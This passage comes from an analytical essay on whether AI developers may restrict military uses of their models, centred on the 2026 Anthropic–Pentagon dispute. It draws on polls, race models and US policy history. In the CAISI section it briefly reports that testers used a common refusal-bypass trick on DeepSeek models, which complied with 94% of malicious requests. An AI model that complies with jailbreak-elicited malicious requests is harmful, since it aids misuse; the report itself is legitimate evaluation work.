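A developer that declines to supply a model for fully autonomous weapons gives no orders to anyone. The president still commands the armed forces, Congress can still fund the weapons, and officers can still deploy them with someone else's software. Thayer concedes that a company may decline the government's business. Luckey apparently does not. He says that he follows the government on whom he "can and cannot sell to", but permission to sell is different from an instruction to sell. His reasoning would also apply to individuals. If turning down lawful defence work were undemocratic, an engineer who refused a job at Anduril would be undermining democracy too.

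A law that permits the armed forces to do something leaves everyone else free not to help. In 2016 Pfizer restricted distribution of several of its products to keep prisons from using them in lethal injections, although execution was legal in many American states. Those states kept the power to execute people but had to get their drugs elsewhere or change their methods.

An objector can rightly say that national defence is special because everyone's safety depends on it. That is why legislatures have passed laws that let governments conscript soldiers and direct production. But Congress would not have needed to give the president power to compel suppliers, as it did in the Defense Production Act, if every supplier already had a duty to sell whatever the military could lawfully use.

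The state can also choose another vendor. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, points out that the Pentagon has already deployed dozens of models with published weights, so it would have AI even if every large technology company refused to supply it. He calls Anthropic's stance "primarily posturing" that may well be worth the cost of the lost contracts. One can therefore defend a company's freedom to refuse without believing its reasons are good.

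Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, would prefer legislation to set the limits. They argue that if the public finds mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable, it needs new legal restrictions on the military. If people dislike the government forcing companies to give way, they add, people should strengthen the legal protections around procurement. Schneier and Sanders seem right about who should have the final word. But their answer gives a developer little guidance on what to sell in the meantime, because bills before Congress bind nobody until they pass.

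Amodei also defends his position by appealing to democracy. Hours after the supply-chain-risk designation, he told CBS that defending the country includes upholding its democratic tradition, according to WBUR (2026). He means democratic values, whereas his critics are concerned with democratic procedure. Mass surveillance can damage both, because a government that can watch its opponents, journalists and voters can weaken the elections from which its authority derives. The critics' objection is therefore weaker against Anthropic's surveillance limit than against its weapons limit, which mostly concerns how the country fights abroad.

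### Refusal, terms and veto

The phrase "private veto" runs together several arrangements that leave the state with very different amounts of control.

When a company refuses a contract, the armed forces do not yet rely on its product, and officials know they must plan without it. The democratic objection is therefore weak in this case, unless nobody else can supply a substitute.

If a company attaches terms to a contract, the state decides whether to accept them. A limit that a ministry has signed has some democratic authority, because officials answerable to elected leaders agreed to it. One respondent to a March 2026 survey complained that Anthropic could not take $200 million and then say how the government might use its technology. But both disputed limits predated the government's request to drop them, and Anthropic had as much right to decline that request as the government had to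 make it.

Terms cause more trouble when someone has to interpret them. Anthropic bars mass surveillance of Americans, but it may be unclear whether searching the phone records of 5,000 people counts. If the company can decide that question during an investigation and cut off service if it objects, the term works much like a veto. A contract can avoid this by letting the department's interpretation stand during an operation, sending disputes to a court or arbitrator afterwards, and requiring the company to give notice before it stops service. Amodei's promise to keep Claude available during a handover would serve the same purpose as the notice requirement.

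A veto during an operation is the power to stop a particular use after forces have begun to depend on the product. Thayer is right that the power to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage, because a commander cannot plan around a decision the supplier has yet to make. The Washington Times article is also right that a radar set came with no such power, but this is largely because its manufacturer could not switch it off remotely, as a company can with a model it runs on its own servers.

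Anthropic has no such switch on the department's classified networks, but OpenAI says it runs the classifiers in its own classified deployment. OpenAI, which accepted "all lawful purposes", may therefore be closer to holding an operational veto than Anthropic, which the department blacklisted.

### Starlink and Crimea

Critics of private power over war often cite Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. In 2022 Ukraine tried to attack the Russian fleet near occupied Crimea with naval drones that depended on the service. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his biography of Musk that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout* quotes the passage. Such an order would have been a full veto of an ally's operation while it was under way.

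Isaacson withdrew this account in September 2023. The Ukrainians had wrongly thought that coverage extended to Crimea. They asked Musk to enable it for the attack, and he refused. A day later Isaacson added that he had mistakenly thought Musk first decided on the policy that night (Fortune, 2023). Musk now told him that the policy was older. It remains unclear whether coverage near the coast had ever been active. The Washington Post, which had published an extract, corrected it to say that Musk had "already disabled" coverage there, according to The Daily Wire. Musk maintains that the regions were never active and that SpaceX deactivated nothing.

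On the corrected account, SpaceX refused to extend a service rather than interrupting one. Mediaite's *Walter Isaacson Corrects Reporting on Elon Musk Cutting Ukrainian Military's Access* calls this a significant difference from secretly subverting a live operation. Musk gave a reason that resembles the argument from complicity, saying that if SpaceX had agreed, it would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation." Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, replied that civilians and children were dying because the service was unavailable (Snopes, 2023).

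However, the refusal had several of the faults of a veto. Ukraine's planners discovered the limit only after they were committed. They then had to appeal to one man, Musk, who refused because his own forecast was that the attack could start a major war. Isaacson thought the forecast was probably correct, but even a correct forecast would not have given Musk the authority to decide for Ukraine, whose voters could not remove him. SpaceX could have avoided much of the problem by giving Ukraine a written coverage map and naming the person who could change the coverage. The planners might then have found another communications link or target.

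Anthropic's limits differ from Starlink's in that the department knew about them well before it objected. A closer parallel to Starlink's would be a trained refusal that a model's developer had not disclosed and that officers discovered during a mission.

### Monopoly and surprise

The democratic objection gets stronger as a supplier comes closer to monopoly. If several companies offer similar models, the state can respond to one company's refusal by buying from another, though it will spend somewhat more and may get a slightly worse model. But if only one company can supply what the armed forces need, that company decides what they can do by refusing, even though it gives them no orders.

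In early 2026 the department did not depend on a single developer. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that it was pressing four leading AI companies to allow "all lawful purposes". But replacing a model takes time, because the department has to test the new one and contractors build products around a particular supplier. The department may therefore be able to replace a developer easily over a year but not within a week.

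The state's choice of vendors can also shrink. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) opens with the "Last Supper" of 1993, a Pentagon dinner for about two dozen executives of leading defence contractors. Mergers over the following years left the Pentagon with only a handful of large suppliers. If the enormous cost of AI development leads to similar consolidation, the reply that the state may choose another vendor will be much weaker.

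Companies could produce the same effect by acting together. If all four had refused to supply models for fully autonomous weapons, the department would have had to rely on smaller firms or models with published weights. A limit that prevents a use is much harder to reconcile with democracy than one that everyone else ignores and that achieves little, because the companies have then made the decision for the country. This matters little to a developer that only wants to avoid complicity, but the argument about adversaries depends on limits that work, so its proponents have more to justify.

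The objection is also stronger when a limit is harder to foresee. A published exclusion for fully autonomous weapons lets officials decide in advance whether to sign. A vague term leaves them guessing about borderline cases, and an undisclosed refusal trained into a model gives them no chance to object. It is worse still if an executive reserves the right to judge each operation, because officials then have no rule to consult. By this standard, Anthropic's contractual limits are among the easier ones to defend, though officials could still be surprised by how the word "mass" is interpreted.

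### When the executive acts alone

Luckey says authority belongs with "legislators and elected leaders", but legislators had little part in the dispute. Congress did not enact Hegseth's strategy on any-lawful-use terms or Directive 3000.09.

Thompson wrote in his essay that one possible outcome was the government destroying Anthropic or removing Amodei. The journalist Nilay Patel called that a case for fascism. The writer John Gruber (2026) read it as a case against corporatocracy, but complained that Congress was absent from the whole affair. He gave the department's name as an example, since only Congress can legally change it.

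A supporter of the department can answer that voters elect the president too, and that Congress deliberately leaves many military decisions to the executive. A defence secretary acting for an elected president does have a much better claim to decide military policy than a company's chief executive. But that claim is weaker than one based on a statute, which representatives have debated and the courts can apply. A company that refuses a minister's contract term is therefore not defying a settled decision by the people. If Hegseth had invoked the Defense Production Act, by contrast, he would have relied on a power that Congress granted.

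Without Congress's involvement, the minister's insistence has less authority and the company remains free to decline, although the company has no mandate either. Many Americans seem to care about the distinction between the president and Congress in military matters. In a March 2026 poll with the *Economist*, YouGov (2026) found that 56% thought Trump should have sought authorisation from Congress before ordering strikes on Iran, while 28% did not.

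### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Between 25 February and 12 March 2026, at least five surveys asked Americans about companies that restrict military use of AI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, commissioned Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026). Two groups that campaign on AI policy and civil liberties published their own polls: Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) and Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026). The others were the *Economist* poll, which YouGov (2026) summarised, and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

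| Source | Dates and sample | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | 25 February; 1,976 adults | Should companies be allowed to restrict their technology, including for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, or have to give the military full access? | 53% allowed to restrict; 29% full access |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 6–8 March; 2,200 adults | What should the government do if a company refuses domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons? | 41% negotiate limits or safeguards; 16% ban the company from US business; 12% require it to allow the uses; 31% not sure |
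| Demand Progress | 6–8 March; 1,251 likely voters | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations? | 53% no |
| YouGov | 6–9 March; 1,563 adult citizens | Should companies be able to restrict military use, or the military be able to use the tools any way it wants? | 44% companies; 25% military |
| Change Research | 8–12 March; 1,541 registered voters | What should happen if a company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes? | 42% company decides; 23% compromise; 17% military may use it |

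More people supported the companies than full military access in every poll that offered that choice, but the wording made a large difference. When Morning Consult asked whether companies have a responsibility to set limits even if the government wants to use their products differently, 67% agreed. Support fell to 53% when the alternative was full access for the military. In a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, negotiating was the most popular answer, but the poll did not offer the obvious alternative of buying from another company.

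Agreement also depends on who writes the statement. In April, YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026) showed 1,120 adult citizens passages that the defence software company Palantir had posted online. Respondents agreed by 52% to 20% that Silicon Valley's engineering elite has an obligation to take part in defending the nation. That view is compatible with letting companies exclude a few uses, since a company can help defend a country without helping in every way. But respondents saw only Palantir's side, and people tend to agree with a confident statement when they aren't shown an opposing one.

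Republicans and Democrats differed sharply once the dispute was well known. In YouGov's survey, Democrats sided with the companies by 64% to 10%, and Republicans sided with the military by 47% to 24%. When Change Research described the quarrel and named Hegseth, 62% of Republicans sided with him and 14% with Anthropic. In Morning Consult's earlier survey, 43% of Republicans would have allowed companies to restrict such uses. The later questions were worded differently and followed a public fight with a Republican administration, so it is unclear how much each of these affected the answers.

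Small differences between these polls mean little. EMI Research Solutions (2026), which supplies respondents to other researchers, found 47% support for company restrictions overall, but support ranged from 36% to 52% depending on the online panel. It also found more support among men than women, the reverse of what Change Research found, and almost no difference between the parties. EMI sells a service that combines panels and did not publish its sample size, so its figures need some caution too. Still, the 16-point gap between panels is much larger than the margins of error of two to four points pollsters usually report.

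Opinion on the uses themselves is more consistent, at least for weapons. Morning Consult found that 79% think a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of both Democrats and Republicans. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 randomly chosen adults, found that 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. That question was broad enough to cover systems in which a person approves each target, which Anthropic permits, so some of the public may want stricter limits than the company does.

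Support for surveillance depends more on how the question describes it. Americans split 45% to 44% in favour of military surveillance "for security purposes" in a Quinnipiac poll. But 62% told Americans for Responsible Innovation that the government probably or definitely should not use AI to track citizens' communications and movements continuously. Demand Progress also found more opposition to forcing companies to help analyse Americans' personal data (66%) than to forcing them to help with military operations (53%).

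### AI workers and former officials

In 2020, two years after Google staff protested against work for the Pentagon, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published an early survey of AI professionals. Most of the 160 American respondents felt positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the Department of Defense. Discomfort with how the department would use their work was a leading reason for reluctance. The survey was done before the department bought large language models, and its sample was too small to represent the whole profession, but it is evidence against the idea that AI workers were generally hostile to the military.

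Workers' opinions have only limited bearing on who is entitled to set the limits. Employees can refuse to build something, and a company that ignores their objections may lose people it cannot easily replace. This gives managers a practical reason to set limits. They also have a moral reason if they think employees should not have to take part in work they consider wrong. But engineers have no more right than executives to decide defence policy for everyone else.

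In a March 2026 letter, a bipartisan group of former defence and intelligence officials asked Congress to investigate Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk (Rocco, 2026, *New Poll*). The signatories included Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, and another of its leaders, so the letter and that organisation's poll are not independent signs of support for Anthropic. However, the signatories have experience of running the institutions concerned, which weakens any suggestion that only Silicon Valley objected.

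### What opinion can show about legitimacy

Political theorists may call an authority legitimate because people accept it or because it has a right to decide, and surveys measure only acceptance. The 2026 polls still count against one version of the democratic objection, that a company is imposing its ethics on a public that rejects them. Luckey wants such decisions to be "in the hands of the people", and most respondents said they want a human to decide when to kill.

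A favourable poll does not authorise a company to act for the public. Survey respondents answer in a few seconds, often about something unfamiliar, and do not have to balance their answers against other needs. In Morning Consult's survey, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Democracies give decisions to representatives partly so that someone will study the details and answer for the result. If a favourable poll gave Anthropic authority, an unfavourable one next year would take it away, and a developer with far worse aims could claim the same authority whenever it was popular.

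When Morning Consult asked respondents whom they trusted most with decisions about AI, 14% chose AI companies, the same share as chose the military, and 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board. In Change Research's survey, some of the people who rejected all the main answers called for Congress to write the rules. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 68% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. These people may well accept company limits as a stopgap while preferring law. But the Annenberg question did not mention the military, so it doesn't show how many of them want Congress to overrule the Pentagon.

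## Incentive models and policy documents: do states watch only their adversaries?

Anyone who prefers laws to limits set by companies has to trust governments to take the relevant dangers into account. According to the argument about adversaries, this trust is misplaced when a danger threatens the whole world, because states focus mainly on their rivals.

### A state's share of a global loss

A public good benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. A lower risk of nuclear war or of an engineered pandemic is a public good for the whole world. Every country benefits from other countries' precautions, so each has a reason to let the others pay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to threats to humanity's survival in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He added that most of the people who would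 benefit have not been born yet, so even a world government would undervalue precautions if it cared only about the living. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) gives much the same reasons for expecting both markets and governments to spend too little on reducing extinction risk.

Suppose a military use of AI has a probability p of causing a global loss H, and a state would bear a share s of that loss. A state that counts only its own share accepts the use whenever

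gain > p × s × H

but the world as a whole comes out ahead only if the gain exceeds p × H. Let H be 1000, p 1% and s 4%, which is roughly the United States' share of the world's population. The state's threshold is then 0.4 and the world's is 10. A use worth 3 looks like a bargain to the state, which expects to lose only 0.4, although the expected loss to the world is 10.

The result is worse if every state reasons this way. Suppose 25 states of equal size each adopt a use worth 3 to them, and each adoption carries a separate 1% chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 22%. Each state would lose 40 if that happened, so each has an expected loss of about 9 for a gain of 3. No state would do better by abstaining alone, but all of them would be better off if none had adopted the use.

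Military rivalry makes this worse by raising a state's gain above the world's. If a weapon is worth 3 to one state only because it leaves a rival 3 worse off, the state counts a gain of 3 even though the world gains nothing.

However, the formula predicts that states will give global harm some weight, though too little. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's economic output, and with s at 25% its threshold rises to 2.5. If the catastrophe would destroy the country itself, the state would lose everything it has, so even a purely selfish government should refuse most gains that carry a 1% chance of that. States are most likely to neglect a risk when its probability is small or experts dispute it, which is true of most of the catastrophes people fear from military AI.

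### Racing and cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can compensate by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

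Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all n teams choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it, where e is the enmity between teams. Lowering safety also raises the chance of disaster by ε/n. These effects balance at s = μ/(en), and the teams choose full safety if μ is at least en. Halving the enmity therefore reduces the danger as much as halving the number of teams.

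Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 1, meaning the largest possible advantage in skill is no greater than the advantage from dropping all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
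|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, so it is careful only if it is well ahead. Adding teams usually increases the risk too, but it reduces the risk if skill counts for much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability.

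The model supports the claim that hostile competitors neglect a danger they share. But it assumes a single race with one winner, and teams that cannot make agreements. A better targeting system seldom settles a contest between armed forces permanently, so the pressure to skip testing it should be weaker than in the model. The model's teams also need not be states, since companies fit it at least as well.

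Some behavioural evidence supports the same pattern. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants reacted to their opponent's last move, and that those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The participants were playing a simplified game, without the advisers, laws and treaties that a government has.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, is in a state's interest. It argues that racing increases the danger to the country that races, may bring smaller benefits than supporters think, and makes opponents more likely to race too. Supporters see a prisoner's dilemma in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. If the paper is right, states that race are partly mistaken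 about their own interests, and better evidence might change their minds.

### What American policy screens for

#### Export controls

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to slow China's military modernisation. It defined these chips by their processing power and the speed of the connections between them. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that American officials came to treat computing power as a measure of danger because they can count chips and license shipments, whereas intentions and effects are hard to observe.

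Export controls on chips don't cover many military uses of AI. Ukraine's forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, and these run on modest hardware. Someone in China compiled a set of images for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers, which doesn't require restricted chips either. The controls also don't limit how American forces use chips at home. A government mainly worried about global harm would screen for dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen, no matter who had them.

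President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI came closer to this. It singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, citing the risk of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber attacks. The test was still computing power, but the harms it was meant to prevent did not depend on which country caused them. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office.

American policy has not always made rivals its first concern, either. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a wider framework that also covered exports of model weights. Within four months, under Trump, the department announced that it would withdraw the framework, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. That December the administration approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to selected customers in China, with the government taking a share of the revenue. A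 state that watched only its adversaries would probably not have approved those sales. Gupta and Reddie conclude that because officials never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, the debate became bargaining over industrial interests.

#### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US Commerce Department has an office that tests AI models. In June 2025 the department renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its mission towards standards, national security and competitiveness, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*. In its announcement, the department told CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI was also to assess adversaries' AI systems, including for hidden back doors and foreign influence, and to guard against foreign regulation that would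 burden American companies.

This remit includes at least one global danger, since pathogens spread across borders. CAISI's best-known publication, however, is its September 2025 report on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. That finding is useful to anyone worried about misuse in any country, but CAISI presented it largely as a reason to prefer American products. CAISI has also tested American models with their developers' cooperation. That same month, OpenAI described how CAISI had found security flaws in an OpenAI product. So CAISI does look for dangers at home, even though its mission is partly to help American companies compete.

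#### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

The best evidence that the US government can consider more than its rivals is the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which Biden issued in October 2024. Its first aim was American leadership, but it also called for a stable international framework for governing AI.

A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), contained the detailed rules. It forbade agencies to use AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. They also could not remove the human "in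 the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Only the nuclear prohibition clearly concerned a global catastrophe. But the framework also classed certain uses as "high-impact", including work on biological materials that someone might accidentally turn into weapons, and malware that could spread by itself. Before such a use, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone who hadn't helped develop it evaluate it. The agency was supposed to proceed only if the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. Officials had to consider risks to human rights and international norms as well as to national security, so they had to weigh more than their own state's share of the loss. Autonomous weapons fell outside these rules because Directive 3000.09 already covered them.

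None of this is still in force. In June 2026 Trump's national security memorandum on AI rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which includes the framework. The new memorandum promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", and orders the intelligence agencies to give priority to foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness. It requires respect for civil liberties and calls for precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. But the published text does not address any danger that AI might pose to all countries together. Both the memorandum and the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy fit the adversary argument well.

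The memorandum rescinded the ban without ordering what it had prohibited. It told officials to write a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, and either could contain the nuclear rule. The privacy organisation EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies get little guidance on protecting rights in the meantime. But Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week as signs of a more cautious approach. Both readings have some basis. Trump wants military AI to be reliable, well tested and controllable, which reduces the chance of an accident, but he removed rules about what the armed forces may do with a system that works as intended.

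### When states restrain themselves

States have sometimes given up weapons that endanger everyone. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole category of weapons. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. If states cared only about what their rivals might gain, it would be hard to explain why so many signed these treaties.

A sceptic can reply that these treaties suited the states that promoted them. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, when officials doubted their military value, and the Soviet Union joined the convention while secretly running an enormous weapons programme. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while restraining everyone else. These are good reasons to doubt that the governments acted out of concern for humanity.

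But the treaties did not have to rely on such concern. In the example of the 25 states, each would give up a gain of 3 if the other 24 did the same, because it would then avoid an expected loss of 9. A treaty makes this exchange possible, so states can reduce a global danger for selfish reasons if they can make agreements and detect enough of the cheating. Public-goods theory predicts that states acting separately will neglect such dangers, but it predicts much less about states that negotiate.

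Agreements on AI have been weaker so far. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had much to gain from handing that decision to a machine, so each gave up little by agreeing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may be unable to verify whether other countries' nuclear weapons are under human control. Still, two rivals publicly recognised a danger to both. When Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum, he did not withdraw the joint statement, but he removed a domestic rule that would have helped to carry it out.

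In September 2026, after Trump met Xi, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments agreed to talk but did not limit any military use. Negotiations on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty either. So states have noticed some global dangers from AI, but they have not yet accepted a limit that requires sacrifice to reduce those dangers.

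### The same calculation for a company

Even if states neglect global harm, developers won't necessarily take better account of it. A company's owners and staff bear a much smaller share of a global loss than a country does. If their share is 0.1%, the threshold in the earlier example falls from 0.4 to 0.01, so the company has one-fortieth of the state's reason to be careful. The company also earns money from the sale, and its shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however large the damage to others.

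*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to three AI companies. Each decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Faster research raises the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three, but the fastest company is more likely to win commercial leadership. In the model, companies that race reach the most advanced AI in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the pace in their joint interest, they take 69 months, with a 6% chance.

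Gan adds up the monthly hazard of catastrophe over the whole period and calculates how far this total must fall for a company to accept one more month of delay. For racing companies the total is about 1.39, which corresponds to the 75% chance. A racing company requires a fall of 0.083, which would lower the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. Under a common rule, a fall of 0.0025 is enough. Of the 0.083, 0.0025 comes from ordinary impatience for profits, 0.005 from ignoring the risk to the other two companies, and 0.075 from the contest for leadership. Companies in this model behave much as states do according to the adversary argument, because their preoccupation with rivals affects their decisions far more than their indifference to the harm they cause others.

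The numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 75% from a forecasting group and set the strength of the contest so that companies would race at the assumed speed. The contest matters less if the starting chance of catastrophe is 25%. But the model makes companies look better than it should in one respect, because even the common rule counts only losses to the companies themselves.

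Gan's results are discouraging for a developer that acts alone. If one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Most of that fall occurs because the careful company no longer adds its own share of the danger. Restricting a military use may not remove even that share, because the dangerous use still goes ahead if another developer supplies the model.

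#### Safety frameworks under competition

Developers' own policies show the same pressure. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The version in force since 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had already written in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

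Anthropic's new condition closely matches the behaviour of the leading team in *Racing to the Precipice*, which is careful in proportion to its lead. The change may be reasonable, because if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its place, the world may be no safer. But defence ministries make the same argument about their adversaries, and anyone who accepts it from a company has to take it seriously from a state. The new policy does commit Anthropic to publishing safety plans and risk reports, which may help outsiders judge its decisions.

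These frameworks also set thresholds mainly by what a model could help someone do, such as build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. They were written largely with criminals, terrorists and models that escape control in mind, and offer little guidance on whether a nuclear-armed government should connect a model to its early-warning system. A developer could follow its framework and still sell a model for a use that makes nuclear war more likely.

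Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, but it does not fill the gap. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

### What could make a developer more careful than a state

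A developer may have less to gain than the state. Suppose a use is worth 3 to a defence ministry but would earn the developer only 0.005 in profit. The developer refuses because its expected share of the global loss is 0.01, although the ministry would go ahead. This could easily happen at a company that sells mainly to civilians. But the ministry can afford to offer far more, or can threaten the company's other business, so caution that depends only on a low price is unlikely to last. Trump's 2026 memorandum adds to the pressure by directing agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which include rapid adoption of AI.

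Customers can also punish carelessness. In the race model of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams divide a market in proportion to their speed, but a team that ignores safety may be found out and lose all its income. If ignoring safety doubles a team's speed, its share rises from a half to two-thirds, but its expected income falls once the chance of exposure is above one in four. Armed forces have no customers to lose. However, a developer's civilian customers may never hear of a dangerous use on a classified network.

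A company's leaders may care about more than its profits. The formula assumes that a decision-maker counts only its own losses, but an executive who counts everyone's would apply the world's threshold of 10. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. This permits unselfish decisions but doesn't guarantee them, and investors or new managers may have other priorities. Officials can also be unselfish, and the 2024 framework suggests that some were. A company has an advantage here only if its leaders care more about the world than the government does, or are freer to act on that concern. It is plausible that they are freer, because a company has no hostile army to defend against and can lose a contract without putting its country at risk.

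One test of such care is what a company gives up. Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits was costly, so it is better evidence than a published statement of values. But the limits concern domestic surveillance and unreliable weapons, so the refusal is little evidence of how the company would treat a profitable use that endangered the whole world. The change to its scaling policy is more relevant to that question, because it made Anthropic's caution depend on its competitors.

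Unlike developers, states can also bind others. A government can tax or punish a careless company, and it can offer to hold back if a rival state does the same. Companies that agreed to withhold products or slow their research could violate competition law, and a company that secretly broke the agreement would profit greatly. The theory of public goods therefore supports letting developers act while governments fail to do so, but it gives a stronger reason for getting governments to agree.

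### Security limits that pay

A developer can gain commercially from limits it defends on security grounds. Amodei has argued for strict controls on chip exports to China, which would slow both the Chinese military and Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Trump's 2026 memorandum offers American companies help against "malicious distillation attacks", in which someone trains a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one. This protects both the country's lead in AI and the companies' revenue. Such policies may still be right, but the profit is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share in it.

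Rules based on computing power also favour large companies within the United States. Gupta and Reddie note that these companies can afford secure buildings, reports and outside evaluators, while small laboratories often cannot. If officials depend on the same companies for both access to models and evidence about the models' dangers, the companies can influence which risks get attention. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* warns that government purchasing could also let a few firms capture policy.

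Secrecy is harder to judge because it can keep a developer's research from hostile states while also protecting the developer's lead. In Gan's model, companies that immediately published every finding would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. In practice, companies would publish more slowly and less completely, and foreign rivals would read their work too, so the security reason for secrecy may still be sound. But a company that keeps its lead through secrecy would struggle to judge that reason impartially.

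A limit on a developer's own sales is less suspect than one that keeps competitors out of a market. Anthropic lost a customer over its two military limits, which did nothing to stop other developers from selling to that customer. The limits may also have helped Anthropic commercially, since more Americans sided with the companies than with the military, and a reputation for principle can attract customers and staff. Cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party also cost Anthropic revenue, but it kept a powerful model away from potential competitors, so it is weaker evidence of concern for the world.

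## The legal record: how far regulation lags behind military AI

States can bind others in ways that companies cannot, but they often take years to agree on a rule. According to the argument from regulatory lag, developers should set limits in the meantime. The length of the lag depends on the starting date. In 1980 the US Navy first installed Phalanx, a gun that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself. The Department of Defense wrote its first rules for autonomous weapons in 2012 and has used Claude Gov only since March 2025. The world has gone without a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than 45 years since Phalanx was installed, but lawmakers have had less than two years to respond to the department's use of Claude Gov.

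### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

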